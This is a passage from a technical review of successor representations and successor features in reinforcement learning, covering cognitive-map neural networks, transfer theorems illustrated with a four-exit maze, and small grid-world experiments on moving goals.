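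This time the training labels came from M itself, with ten steps and three different discount factors. The cluster score in the table is 0 when groups overlap completely and approaches −1 when they are well separated.

| Discount factor γ | Accuracy | Cluster score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | −0.322 |
| 0.7 | 30% | −0.355 |
| 1.0 | 35% | −0.403 |

Stoewer and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at about 30%, because an animal has three nearest neighbours on average. The network reached twice that at γ = 0.3, so the maximum cannot hold there, probably because M counts the starting state. This first visit makes up 70% of each row at that γ, so a network that repeated the animal it was shown would be right most of the time.

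With γ = 1.0, the species form groups that match mammals, insects and amphibians. The researchers suggest that abstract concepts could originate this way. The preprint's full title refers to the "emergence" of such concepts, while the 2023 journal title uses the more cautious "putative emergence". But features such as fur, lungs and legs already separate these classes, and the study does not compare the map with a direct clustering of the features.

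The network could also estimate missing features. Given a jaguar, which was not among the 32 species, with three of its seven features missing, it produced a weight for each known species. Averaging the known animals' features with these weights gave an estimate for the jaguar. The estimates were generally good for yes-or-no features and less good for height and body weight. Across the test animals, they were off by 5% to 25% of the largest possible error when no feature was missing, and by up to 40% when six were. The headline accuracy of "up to 95%" therefore applies to the case where the network had all seven features as input.

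In *Conceptual Cognitive Maps Formation with Neural Successor Networks and Word Embeddings*, Stöwer, Schilling and colleagues (2023) replaced the handmade features with word embeddings. These are lists of numbers, learned from large amounts of text, that place words with similar uses close together. They took 20 words each for animals, vehicles and furniture, and used the similarity between embeddings as the transition table. At γ = 1.0, the three categories formed clusters, scoring −0.43 for the training words and −0.39 for 30 new ones.

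The new words landed near the right categories, which is a modest form of generalisation. However, the embeddings already place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "sofa". The study gives no cluster score for the raw embeddings, so readers cannot tell whether the successor representation improved on them. It also gives no accuracy figure.

### Digits and their names

The most ambitious of these models combines images with words. In *Multi-Modal Cognitive Maps based on Neural Networks trained on Successor Representations*, Stoewer, Schilling and colleagues (2024) paired images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with the word embedding for each digit. One branch of the network processes the image, another processes the word, and further layers combine the two. The output layer has one unit for each of the 1,000 to 10,000 training examples. During training the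 network often received only the image or only the word, so that it would learn to work with either one alone.

The digit labels define the transition table. An image is never followed by an image of a different digit, and is equally likely to be followed by any image of the same digit. The network therefore learned from human labels, as an ordinary classifier does.

With such a table, looking further ahead adds nothing. One step from a 7 leads to a random 7, and so do two steps or ten. This means that T² = T, and every higher power is T as well, so the sum for the successor representation shrinks to

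M = I + cT, where c = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

A row of M thus shows which digit the image belongs to, with an extra peak at the image itself.

That peak explains why the network learned to predict the successor labels for its training images but not for new ones. Its accuracy on the training images reached about 40% after 1,000 rounds and passed 90% after 5,000, while its accuracy on new images stayed near zero. Stoewer and colleagues explain that M makes each state very likely to be its own successor, and a new image has no place of its own in the table. When they used T for the labels instead, accuracy on new images rose to about 5%. Neither figure means that the network could not recognise digits, because it had to pick out one particular entry from a set of 1,000 images with about 100 of each digit.

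A better measure of recognition is how often the network found the right word for a new image. Stoewer and colleagues obtained the word by averaging the stored word embeddings, weighted by the network's output. The result was correct 75% of the time with 1,000 training images and 93% with 10,000. When the network went from a noisy word embedding to an image, the averaged pictures were recognisable for all ten digits.

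All stored examples of a digit share one word, so finding the word amounts to identifying the digit, which is what standard classifiers do. Stoewer and colleagues do not compare their network with a standard classifier. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, typically identifies more than 90% of new MNIST digits correctly after training on 1,000 images, and about 98% after 10,000. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Erlangen network also had to learn to work from words alone, but its scores of 75% and 93% give no sign of an advantage.

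Stoewer and colleagues also report that they failed to reproduce the coarser and finer maps from their earlier work. This is unsurprising given the formula above, because changing γ only changes c, and the table has no links between digits from which a coarser grouping could form. They describe their cluster scores, which lie between −0.12 and −0.13, as strong clustering, although the word-embedding study had called a score of −0.38 weak. The journal version, *Multi-modal cognitive maps for language and vision based on neural successor representations* (Stöwer, Schilling and colleagues, 2025), repeats the figure of over 90% for inferring one kind of input from the other.

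### The group's case and its newest study

The hippocampus seems to handle places, social relations and concepts with similar machinery, so a single method that works on rooms, grammar and animals might be a step towards the same versatility in machines. The group's case does not depend on beating digit classifiers. Large language models learn mainly from sequences of words, and Stoewer and colleagues argue that a map linking words to images, places and times could give these models the context they lack. They add that a model could use such a map as a memory to check its statements against. They leave the problem of connecting the map to language models for future research.

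The design does have one of the advantages they name, because the network's output points to stored examples and a designer can choose what to store. This is the formula V = MR with memories in place of rewards. If someone replaced the English words in the digit model's memory with French ones, the same network would produce French words without further training. The group does not report such a test, and an ordinary classifier with a list of ten French words would also pass it.

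In the newest study, *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2026) moved from toy data to real text. They trained a deep network on 103 million words and other tokens from Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 20,000. Unlike the 2022 networks, this one learns the successor representation directly, using a version of the temporal-difference rule. From a single word, it predicts the discounted distribution of the words to come for γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which correspond to average horizons of roughly one, two and five words.

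Nouns, verbs and adjectives separated clearly, and finer groups appeared within them, such as colour adjectives and verbs of motion. The groups matched word classes best at short horizons and less well at longer ones, much as M had blurred the classes of the artificial language. Immertreu and colleagues suggest that longer horizons capture context and meaning instead.

Stöwer and colleagues emphasise that the network had no grammatical supervision. This is almost true, but some grammatical information entered the training text because they replaced each word outside the vocabulary with a tag for its word class, such as "unknown noun". They do not list transfer to a second task or better performance than an ordinary language model among their main contributions. They also mention that their group had already found word classes in a deep network trained simply to predict the next word, so word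 classes do not require a successor representation.

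## What theory guarantees about reusing predictions

The Erlangen networks never had to solve a second task, so their results don't show how well stored predictions carry over to one. Theory partly answers this question for tasks that differ only in their rewards, where there is a proven limit on how much an agent can lose by relying on predictions from earlier tasks. The limit holds only under certain conditions, and a maze with four exits is enough to show what happens when they fail.

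### Rewards as weighted sums

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each situation by a list of features, φ (phi), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The features belong to the environment, and the weights w belong to the task. In one of the paper's examples, a producer's production line stays much the same while prices vary, so the goods are the features and the prices are the weights.

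To choose between actions, an agent needs a value for each of them. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Write φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features the agent meets at successive steps, starting with the current state, and E for an expected value. Then

Q(s, a) = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …] = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

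The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum. This leaves ψ (psi), the *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ψ is a row of M, except that the agent may choose its first action freely. The agent can learn ψ with the same temporal-difference rule as M. For a new task, it then needs only a new w, which it can estimate from sampled rewards by ordinary regression.

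Suppose an agent at a junction S goes left or right, then up or down, and leaves the maze by one of four exits. The left-down exit gives a reward of 10, the right-up exit gives 1, and the other two give nothing. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ² = 0.81. Each exit has its own feature, in the order left-up, left-down, right-up, right-down, so the weights are w = (0, 10, 1, 0).

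The agent has stored predictions for only one policy, "always up", under which it tosses a coin at S to choose left or right and then goes up. For the action "left" at S, ψ is (0.81, 0, 0, 0), because under this policy the agent would leave by the left-up exit. For "right", ψ is (0, 0, 0.81, 0). Multiplying by w gives left a value of 0 and right a value of 0.81. The agent therefore goes right and gets 0.81, although going left and then down would have brought 8.1.

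Both predictions are correct for an agent that goes up at the second junction. If this agent started on the left-hand side, it would compare up with down directly, find that down is worth 9, and take it. From S it cannot find that route, because every stored number is a prediction for going up after the first action.

### Choosing among stored policies

The remedy is to store predictions for several policies. When a new task arrives, the agent calculates Q for each stored policy with the new weights, and in every state takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

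π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

This is *generalised policy improvement*. If the agent adds predictions for "always down", its values at S are as follows.

| Stored policy | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Always up | 0 | 0.81 |
| Always down | 8.1 | 0 |
| Higher of the two | 8.1 | 0.81 |

The agent now goes left, then down, and gets 8.1. Both stored policies average less because each chooses its move at S by coin toss. "Always down" averages 4.05.

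Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than any of the stored ones, provided that the predictions are exact. If the agent took the highest-valued action once and then followed the policy that gave this value, it would do at least as well as under any stored policy. Choosing again in the same way at each later step cannot make the result worse. If the predicted values are wrong by up to ε, the combined policy's value can fall below that of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this limit is 20ε, so an error of 0.1 can lower the value by as much as 2. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends the result to games in which two players take turns.

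Barreto and colleagues also conclude that adding policies to an agent's library never makes it do worse. This does not follow from the theorem, and changing the rewards in the maze gives a counterexample. Suppose the rewards are 1 for left-up, 10 for left-down, 0 for right-up and 2 for right-down. With only "always up" in its library, the agent goes left to get the 1, finds at the second junction that down is worth more, and gets 8.1. Now add a policy that goes up on the left and down on the right. Under this policy, going right from S is worth 1.62 and going left is worth 0.81, so the agent goes right and gets 1.62. The combined policy is still at least as good as each stored policy, as the theorem requires, but adding the second policy has reduced the agent's return from 8.1 to 1.62.

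### How much the agent can lose

Doing as well as the old policies is a modest standard if all of them suit the new task badly. A second theorem therefore compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new task, whose values are Q*. It assumes that each stored policy was the best one for some earlier task with weights wⱼ. Then

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φₘₐₓ × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

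The left side is the agent's loss. On the right, ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new task's weights and those of an earlier task, and "min" selects the closest earlier task. φₘₐₓ is the greatest length of the feature vector in any state, which limits how much a difference in weights can change a single reward. ε covers errors in both the stored predictions and the new weights.

The factor in front comes from summing reward differences over time. If the rewards of two tasks never differ by more than δ (delta) at any step, a policy's values in the two tasks differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). Changing the task can lower the old policy's value by up to this amount and raise the best achievable value by up to the same amount, which explains the 2.

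In the maze, this limit is correct but too loose to be useful. Suppose the agent learned "always up" in a task that gave a reward of 1 at both upper exits, so wⱼ = (1, 0, 1, 0). The distance to (0, 10, 1, 0) is about 10, and the theorem limits the loss to about 201. The actual loss is 8.1 − 0.81 = 7.29, and no agent starting at S can lose more than 8.1. If the agent has also learned "always down" in a task that gave a reward of 1 at both lower exits, the loss falls to zero, but the limit is still about 182. The theorem guarantees a small loss when the weights are close, but the loss can also be small when they are far apart. For example, multiplying all the rewards in a task by ten changes its weights a lot but leaves the best policy unchanged.

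The theorem is more informative when the agent has already solved a very similar task, an intuition Barreto and colleagues set out to make precise. Even then, it applies only once the agent knows w. If the agent isn't told the rewards, it has to visit the left-down exit to learn about the reward of 10, and the theorem does not cover this search.

For an agent to do well immediately on a new task, its features should therefore be able to express the new rewards, at least one stored policy should come close to what the task needs, and the dynamics should be the same as before.

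### Rewards that the features cannot express

With one feature per exit, the agent can represent any combination of rewards at the exits. In large environments, it needs to use fewer features than there are possible reward locations, so some rewards fall outside the features' *span*, the set of rewards that some choice of weights reproduces exactly. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) proposes using the rewards of earlier tasks as features. In the maze, one earlier task gave a reward of 1 at both upper exits and another gave 1 at both lower exits, so these tasks would supply two features, "up" and "down".

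These two features' closest fit to the payments (0, 10, 1, 0) is the average at each level, 0.5 for up and 5 for down. Under "always down", left and right now both have a value of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. The agent has both of the policies it needs, but because its features don't distinguish left from right, it has no reason to prefer either. If it goes right, it leaves by the right-down exit with nothing.

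Barreto and colleagues point out that their assumption excludes no reward in principle, because the reward itself can serve as a feature. But an agent that adds a new reward to its features has no stored predictions for it and has to learn them first. The 2019 paper proves that the loss is also limited for rewards outside the span of the features, with a limit that grows with the part of the reward the features miss.

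Designers have to choose the features before they know the tasks. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) calculated which features bring the most reward on average for three kinds of random task. The first gives every state and action its own random reward, the second has a single goal at a random place, and the third has a few scattered rewards of random size and sign.

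The calculation assumes strong *regularisation*, meaning a heavy penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as the exploration that produced the agent's data. The agent stores successor features for the reference policy alone. It fits weights to the new reward, uses them to estimate a value Q̂ for each action, and multiplies the reference policy's probability of taking that action by exp(Q̂/T). It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger T means a stronger penalty, which keeps the agent closer to the reference policy.

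Suppose the reference policy in the maze chooses between the two directions with equal probability at both junctions. Under this policy, the expected discounted reward from S is 4.05 for going left and about 0.41 for going right. With T = 10 and features that capture the rewards exactly, the new policy goes left 59% of the time, and from there goes down 71% of the time. Its expected discounted reward is 3.57, compared with 2.23 for the reference policy and 8.1 for the best route.

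For large T, Ollivier shows that

G(new) = G(reference) + ( ‖Q‖² − ‖Q̂ − Q‖² ) / ( 2T(1 − γ) ) + terms of order 1/T²

G is the expected discounted reward minus the penalty, and Q contains the true values under the reference policy. The double bars measure how much values differ between actions in the same state. An error that raises the value of every action in a state equally therefore does no harm. A feature with the same value at all four exits would be useless, because no decision affects it. The best features are those that the choice of action affects most.

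The best features are the same for all three kinds of task. If the environment involves no chance and γ is close to 1, they are the eigenvectors of M + M* with the largest eigenvalues. Here M is the successor table of the reference policy, with an entry for each pair of state-action combinations, and M* is its counterpart for time running backwards. These features describe broad variations across the environment, like the broad waves in the grid-cell theory of Stachenfeld and colleagues. With γ near 0, fine detail matters instead, because the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its actions. Ollivier also shows that designers cannot find the best features by minimising the average squared error in the recursion for Q, because this error, averaged over random rewards, depends only on the number of independent features.

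The result is strongest when a task requires little change from the reference policy. The proof does not cover tasks that require very different behaviour, such as taking the left-down route every time. The formula neglects terms of order 1/T², and Ollivier accepts that it is unclear how well the approximation holds in practice. Ollivier suggests that the result may still explain why forward-backward representations, which learn similar features, do well in benchmarks.

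The paper offers no method for learning these features. A companion paper, *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025), shows how to train features for average performance on random tasks without assuming a strong penalty. It also identifies a hidden assumption in the usual method, which replaces the true reward with its closest match in the span. That replacement is the best choice on average if rewards in different states are independent, like white noise. Rewards in real tasks are often more structured, and training on white-noise rewards alone can produce unexpectedly narrow features.

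### One changed decision alters earlier predictions

Even with perfect features, the predictions depend on a policy. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with two decision processes that have the same states, the same two actions, *a* and *b*, and the same deterministic transitions. They differ only in the rewards for two transitions. The best policy in one process is always to take *a*, while in the other it is to take *b* in one state and *a* everywhere else. This difference also changes the successor features of the preceding state, even though the best action there is still *a*.

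The same happens at S. For the action "left", ψ is (0.81, 0, 0, 0) under "always up" and (0, 0.81, 0, 0) under "always down". The layout and first action are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the later decision.

How far such a change spreads follows from the definition of M. If the policy changes in a single state k, and M′ is the new table, then

M′(s, j) − M(s, j) = M(s, k) × D(j)

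where D(j) is the same for every starting state s. The predictions for s therefore change in proportion to how often the agent used to visit k from there. A different choice at a busy junction disturbs the predictions of nearly every state, while one at the end of a rarely used corridor disturbs few.

Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features do not transfer between the optimal policies of different tasks, so an agent with a new task can use the old features only as a starting point and must then adjust them. This does not contradict the theorems of Barreto and colleagues, whose agent keeps the old predictions as correct descriptions of old policies and uses them to choose among those policies. Lehnert's agent had one set of successor features rather than a library of them, and how well it did in grid worlds depended on how far the goal moved and how the agent explored. But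 even an agent with a library lacks predictions for the new behaviour it produces by combining old policies, so Barreto and colleagues have it learn these as it acts and add them to the library.

A large enough library of policies could in principle prepare an agent for every weighting of its features. Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of possible weights with balls, each centred on a task that the agent has solved. This can require many policies. Suppose there are three features, only one of which is active at a time, with weights between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9. Values can reach 10, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires every possible task to lie within 0.05 of a solved one. A simple grid that achieves this has 35 × 35 × 35 points, or about 43,000 policies. The guarantee is pessimistic, as the maze example showed, so many fewer policies may be enough in practice.

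*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) replaces the list with a single mathematical object that covers all policies. For each state, this object describes every combination of discounted features that some policy can achieve, so the agent can read off the best policy for any weights. A maze with 100 positions and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but the method builds new policies by combining parts of others, so it does not have to evaluate each one separately. It does need an accurate model of the environment, and the paper reports that the implementation does not scale to large, unknown environments.

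### A blocked passage

All these guarantees assume that actions still lead where they used to. Suppose the left-down passage closes after the agent has stored both policies. The payments are the same, so w is the same, and the stored prediction for "always down" still gives left a value of 8.1. Nothing in the prediction indicates that this value is now wrong, so the agent goes left, finds the way down shut, and leaves by the left-up exit with nothing. Going right would have earned it 0.81.

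The formula for a changed decision also applies here, because the transition table T combines the policy with the dynamics. In the earlier example of three states in a line, shutting the door between B and C lowered B's entry for C by 1 and A's by 0.5, in proportion to the expected visits to B from each state.

Barreto and colleagues suggest that the weights could represent whether a feature is available as well as how desirable it is. If the agent set the weight of the left-down exit to 0, it would go right, which is correct in this maze only because no other route leads to that exit. If there were a detour, the agent would ignore an exit that might still be worth reaching.

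*Robust Successor Features* (2026) proves a limit on the loss when both rewards and dynamics change. The limit has four terms, two of which, the approximation error and the distance between the reward weights, resemble those of Barreto and colleagues. The third measures the distance between the old and new dynamics. The fourth arises because the method's predictions follow the new dynamics only for the first step. Closing a passage changes the probability of a transition from one to zero, the largest change a single transition can undergo, so a limit of this kind guarantees little for an agent that depended on that passage.

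Russek and colleagues propose two repairs for the successor representation. In one, the agent recomputes its long-range predictions from single steps when it has to choose. In the other, it updates them between choices by replaying remembered steps. Both require the agent to store information about individual steps as well as its long-range predictions. With that information, it can update its predictions at S to account for the closed passage without walking the route again.

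### Grouping equivalent states

Successor features can also help an agent decide which states to treat as equivalent, and this knowledge can still apply when the dynamics change. *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2018) uses a strict definition, under which two states are equivalent if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states.

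Their example is a small grid in which only the right-hand column gives a reward. The agent's row doesn't affect any future reward, so all the squares in a column are equivalent, and a 3 × 3 grid can be reduced from nine states to three. *Model features* give equivalent states the same features, so here they encode only the column.

To link successor features to these groups, each group gets one feature, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for all other states. Each action has a table of the expected discounted visits to every group, starting from each group. Lehnert and Littman prove that if these tables predict the visits correctly for every individual state, and the groups also predict the immediate rewards, then each group contains only equivalent states. This holds because the expected visits determine the one-step transitions between groups, just as M determines T for a single policy.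 With a separate table for each action, the agent can recover these transitions for every action.

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) shows that if the condition holds for one policy that treats all members of a group alike, it holds for every such policy. The grouping therefore does not depend on which of these policies is used, although the predicted visits still do.

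The agent can therefore keep the grouping for a new task and discard the old predictions. It relearns how the groups connect and what rewards they give, which takes less experience because there are fewer groups than states. Both rewards and dynamics may change, provided equivalent states stay equivalent. Suppose the agent has learned a task in the maze where both upper exits give a reward of 1 and both lower exits give 0. The left and right junctions are then equivalent, so if the upper passages later close on both sides, the agent has to discover this on only one side. But if the rewards change to (0, 10, 1, 0), the junctions are no longer equivalent, and an agent that treats them as one cannot learn to prefer left.

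In their 2018 paper, Lehnert and Littman tested the idea on random tasks with 50 states in five groups. They learned the grouping from one task and kept it for 20 others with new transitions and rewards, fitting only the predictions between groups. The value errors were small on a scale from 0 to 10. When they moved one state to a different group in each new task, the errors grew, though most stayed below 2. In the worst case, value errors can grow much faster. At γ = 0.9, the paper's error limit multiplies reward errors by 10 and successor-feature errors by 190 times the largest reward.

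A later example with a combination lock shows what happens when the condition holds and when it fails. The lock has three dials with five digits each, and its right-hand dial spins at random. Grouping states that differ only in that dial reduces 125 states to 25. Reusing this grouping sped up learning on a second lock with a new combination and a left-hand dial that turned the other way. On a third lock, the middle dial spun at random instead, so the old grouping ignored a dial that now mattered. An agent that used it learned more slowly than one with no grouping.

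Lehnert and Littman describe this way of learning as a form of model-based reinforcement learning, and its flexibility comes from relearning a small model rather than reusing long-range predictions. It supports more than goal transfer but not structural transfer, because the grouping covers only familiar states. The agent can group the states X, Y and Z of a new maze only if it can tell from their appearance where they belong.

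## Small-maze experiments with new goals

In a maze of a hundred squares, a computer can calculate the correct successor representation for any policy and the best route to any goal. If an agent fails when the goal moves, researchers can compare its predictions with the correct ones and work out whether the fault lies in the predictions, the features or the exploration. These causes are much harder to separate in a large environment. Theory already shows that stored predictions depend on the policy, and in small mazes researchers can measure how much this dependence harms performance and test remedies.

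### A goal in four corners

Lehnert and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2017, on an open ten-by-ten grid. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and its moves went sideways 5% of the time. The comparison method was fitted Q-iteration, which is model-free and directly learns the value of each action in each state. Both methods kept a separate entry for every state and action, so both could represent the correct answer exactly, and any difference between them came from how they learned.

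With a single goal, the successor-feature agent was slower than fitted Q-iteration because it also had to learn the rewards. But when the start and goal shifted by one square every 400 episodes (an episode is one attempt to reach the goal), its performance dropped much less. Keeping the old predictions also worked much better than learning new ones from scratch.

In a harder test, the goal rotated through the four corners, changing every 100 episodes, and the agent always started in the opposite corner. Episodes averaged 34.5 steps with successor features and 99.5 with fitted Q-iteration. The shortest route takes 18 steps, but the averages include episodes in which the agents were still searching. After each change, both agents moved entirely at random at first, then gradually reduced the share of random moves towards 10%.

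When Lehnert and colleagues left out this return to random movement and held the share of random moves at 30% throughout, the successor-feature agent learned the first goal but ran out of time on the next. It succeeded again only when a goal like the first came back. After long training on one corner, the stored predictions contain many visits to that corner and hardly any to the others, so a reward in another corner barely raises the value of any distant action. The agent needs experience of other routes to correct the predictions, but it mostly repeats its old one. A period of random movement takes it to new places and weakens the old habit.

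The two tests also differed in more than exploration. The failing agent spent 400 episodes on each goal instead of 100, which gave it longer to settle into its first policy, and its episodes ended after 200 steps instead of 4,000. An agent that moves entirely at random, and stays put whenever it hits a wall, needs about 600 steps on average to cross such a grid from corner to corner. The shorter limit alone would therefore have made a new goal hard to find. The comparison with fitted Q-iteration is also incomplete, because that method carried its old values into each new task and might have done better starting from scratch.

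In *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, Madarasz (2019) tackled the same problem by giving the agent several successor tables. The agent used the rewards along its recent paths to infer which table suited the current task. In a maze with internal walls, the start and goal changed every 20 trials. The agent knew where the reward was, so the test measured only how well it found routes. With four tables, it needed fewer total steps than an agent with one table or an agent using generalised policy improvement with four.

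Generalised policy improvement performed worse when the number of tables was raised to ten. Madarasz suggests that a vague policy that leads the agent past many places can be valued above a precise policy for a goal close to the new one. The same problem arose in theory in the maze with four exits, where a larger library led the agent to a worse exit.

### Predictions for a fixed policy

Another remedy is to make the predictions independent of the agent's behaviour. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) calculates them for a random walk and keeps them fixed. The agent takes the action with the highest value for a random walker. Its features are eigenvectors of the random walk's transition table, so each successor feature is the original feature multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ), the same factor as in the theory of grid cells. The agent has no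 successor features to learn, and when the goal moves it only has to fit new reward weights.

The test maze had 84 open squares and two goals, which alternated every 250,000 steps. Exploration fell to 10% early in the first task and never rose again, so the agent had no period of random movement to help it after a change. Over five runs, its return nevertheless stayed close to the maximum, with brief dips when the goal moved. A deep Q-network and a method called SimpleSF, which learns successor features from images, lost most of their return at each change. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) introduced SimpleSF and found that it transferred better than its competitors in a grid world with a different wall layout, but with a million steps per task.

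The researchers could trace the small remaining shortfall because the correct values are known. Exact values for a random walker lead to a shortest route from every square to either goal, so the shortfall must come from approximations, such as the limited number of eigenvectors, and not from the choice of a random walk.

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. One version of their agent started with a complete description of the maze, and the other always had access to its current square, whereas the deep Q-network and SimpleSF had to learn from images alone.

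The method also suits this task particularly well. When moves involve no chance and the only reward is a positive one at the goal, an agent that follows the exact values of a random walk always reaches the goal if a random walker could reach it. This guarantee fails when there are also penalties. Suppose a mouse can reach cheese only through a narrow corridor with lava on both sides. A random walker would probably step into the lava, so the corridor gets a negative value and the mouse stays away, although it could walk straight through. For this reason, the researchers removed the lava from their maze.

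### Building a table from longer actions

In *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, Yu and Lengyel (2026) use predictions that depend on the agent's policy but try to make them less sensitive to it. They start from the observation that routes to different goals often share large parts. For example, an agent has to go through the same door to reach either of two places in the next room, even if its individual steps differ.

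The method begins with *options*, which are actions that last several steps, such as "walk to the north door". Each option has its own policy, a set of states in which it can start, and a rule for when it stops. Yu and Lengyel derive their options from eigenvectors of the random walk's successor table. For each eigenvector, the agent learns to move towards states where the eigenvector has higher values, and the option ends where no further step is worthwhile.

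The agent then predicts its visits one option at a time. Suppose that an option takes three steps to reach a door and γ = 0.9. The row for the starting state consists of the discounted visits along the way plus 0.9³ = 0.729 times the row for the door. Averaging over the options that the agent might choose gives

H = B + GH, so H = (I − G)⁻¹B

Here H is the hierarchical successor representation. B contains the discounted visits during one option, and G contains the discounted probability that the option ends in each state. If every option lasts a single step, B is I and G is γT, so H becomes the ordinary successor representation M.

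When the agent can train in the maze beforehand, Yu and Lengyel compute H for the best policy for each of several practice goals and average the results, so that no single goal dominates. They then approximate the averaged table as a product of two tables without negative entries, using *non-negative matrix factorisation*. Each state's row in the first table becomes that state's list of features.

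These features can only add to each other, so each tends to cover one part of the maze, and many are strongest near doorways. Eigenvector features have positive and negative values across all the rooms, so an adjustment that raises values in one room can lower them in another. The published settings keep 104 features, one for every state, so any benefit in these tests comes from the shape of the features, not from a smaller table.

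The agent is an ordinary Q-learner that uses the features in this table to describe each state and learns their weights through practice at every new goal. It does not calculate values directly by multiplying the table by the rewards. It carries over only the state descriptions, which should make the new values easier to learn.

In the main experiment, which had 20 runs, agents in a four-room maze first learned to reach a goal 10 steps from the start, then one 18 steps away. Every agent could use eight options as well as single steps. One agent described each state only by its own label, while the others used rows of M or H, which they learned as they went along. A goal counted as learned when the running average of route length fell below 1.5 times the shortest route, so the threshold for the second goal was 27 steps.

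Both kinds of predictive row transferred better than plain labels, and H transferred better than M (p = 0.008 on a score comparing learning times for the two goals). H also changed less than M between the goals. The advantage over plain labels is harder to interpret, because Yu and Lengyel found in another test that extra options markedly slowed the agent with labels. That agent might have learned faster with single steps alone.

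When features were prepared in advance, learning was faster with the factorised version of H than with eigenvector-style features from M or H. The same factorisation worked poorly on M. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁸ for these comparisons and attributes them to a signed-rank test on 20 runs. With 20 pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can produce is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the reported p-values cannot be right as described, although the ranking of the features may well be correct.

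Generalised policy improvement was a stronger baseline. Yu and Lengyel required the agent using it to find the new goal before it could use its stored policies. Over ten runs, this agent learned about as fast with plain labels as the Q-learner did with the factorised features (p = 0.199). Combining the two methods led to faster learning than either alone, which suggests that better features and a library of policies help in different ways.

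The advantage of H also held in four other layouts, but each agent learned both goals in the same layout. The larger, randomly generated mazes tested exploration rather than whether knowledge of one maze helps in another. Agents received a bonus for visiting less familiar states, calculated from either M or H. With the better of two bonus formulas, agents that used H covered more of the maze than those that used M, and the gap grew with maze size. They also found randomly placed goals more often, which is useful when an agent must find a reward before it can plan a route.

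### New rewards on a slippery floor

*Robust Successor Features* changes the dynamics as well as the rewards. It represents each transition probability as a weighted sum of features, as successor features do for rewards. The agent has one list of weights for the rewards and another for the dynamics, and combines both with its stored predictions to calculate values for a new task.

The test grid has three rows and four columns, with one blocked square, an exit with a reward of 1 and an exit with a penalty of 1. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent sometimes slips to the side. The researchers trained the full method on four combinations, in which the intended move succeeded 65% or 95% of the time and the step penalty was 0.02 or 0.2. They then tested it on 620 combinations of success rate and step penalty. The main comparison method was trained on the same tasks but had no weights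 for the dynamics. Of two reduced versions, one was exposed to changes in only the rewards and the other to changes in only the dynamics.

| Method | Average error in values | Decisions that match the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| No weights for dynamics | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Trained on changing rewards only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Trained on changing dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

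The version trained only on changing dynamics had the least accurate value estimates but made the second-best decisions, because errors in the estimates don't affect a decision if the best action still ranks highest. The gap of about seven percentage points between the full method and the main comparison amounts to less than one square per task in so small a grid.

Nearly all the test tasks lay between the training tasks, so the results show that the method can handle intermediate cases. The agent also received the correct features and weights. In a separate test, it had to estimate the weights from experience, and over the first 50 steps it earned far more reward than a deep Q-network that started from scratch.

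The mathematical guarantee is too loose to explain these results. If γ = 0.9, the stored policies come from floors with success rates of 65% and 95%, and the new floor has a rate of 80%, then the term covering the mismatch in dynamics after the first step allows a loss of at least 540 times the maximum size of a single reward. No agent could lose more than 20 times the maximum size of a single reward. Adding a very different task to the library also weakens the guarantee, because any stored policy might determine the next action and the term therefore depends on the least similar task.

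### Familiar squares and simple competitors

In these tests, the largest change to the environment is a slippery floor. The walls stay in place, and experiments that move them are a separate line of work. In *SUAF*, Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) similarly build features for one environment and one reference policy, then vary the rewards. Such results support transfer to new goals.

Most of the agents also receive a separate state label for each square, so they never have to work out from an image where they are, or recognise that an unfamiliar room has the same layout as a familiar one. Yu and Lengyel chose such mazes to study the representation without the complications of deep learning, and leave larger and continuous environments for future work.

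Another weakness is that none of the comparisons includes an agent that learns the transitions and plans with them. Yet the prepared version of the hierarchical method and one version of the random-walk method build their features from an accurate transition table. A standard planning algorithm could use that table to calculate the best route to any goal in a maze of a hundred squares almost instantly.

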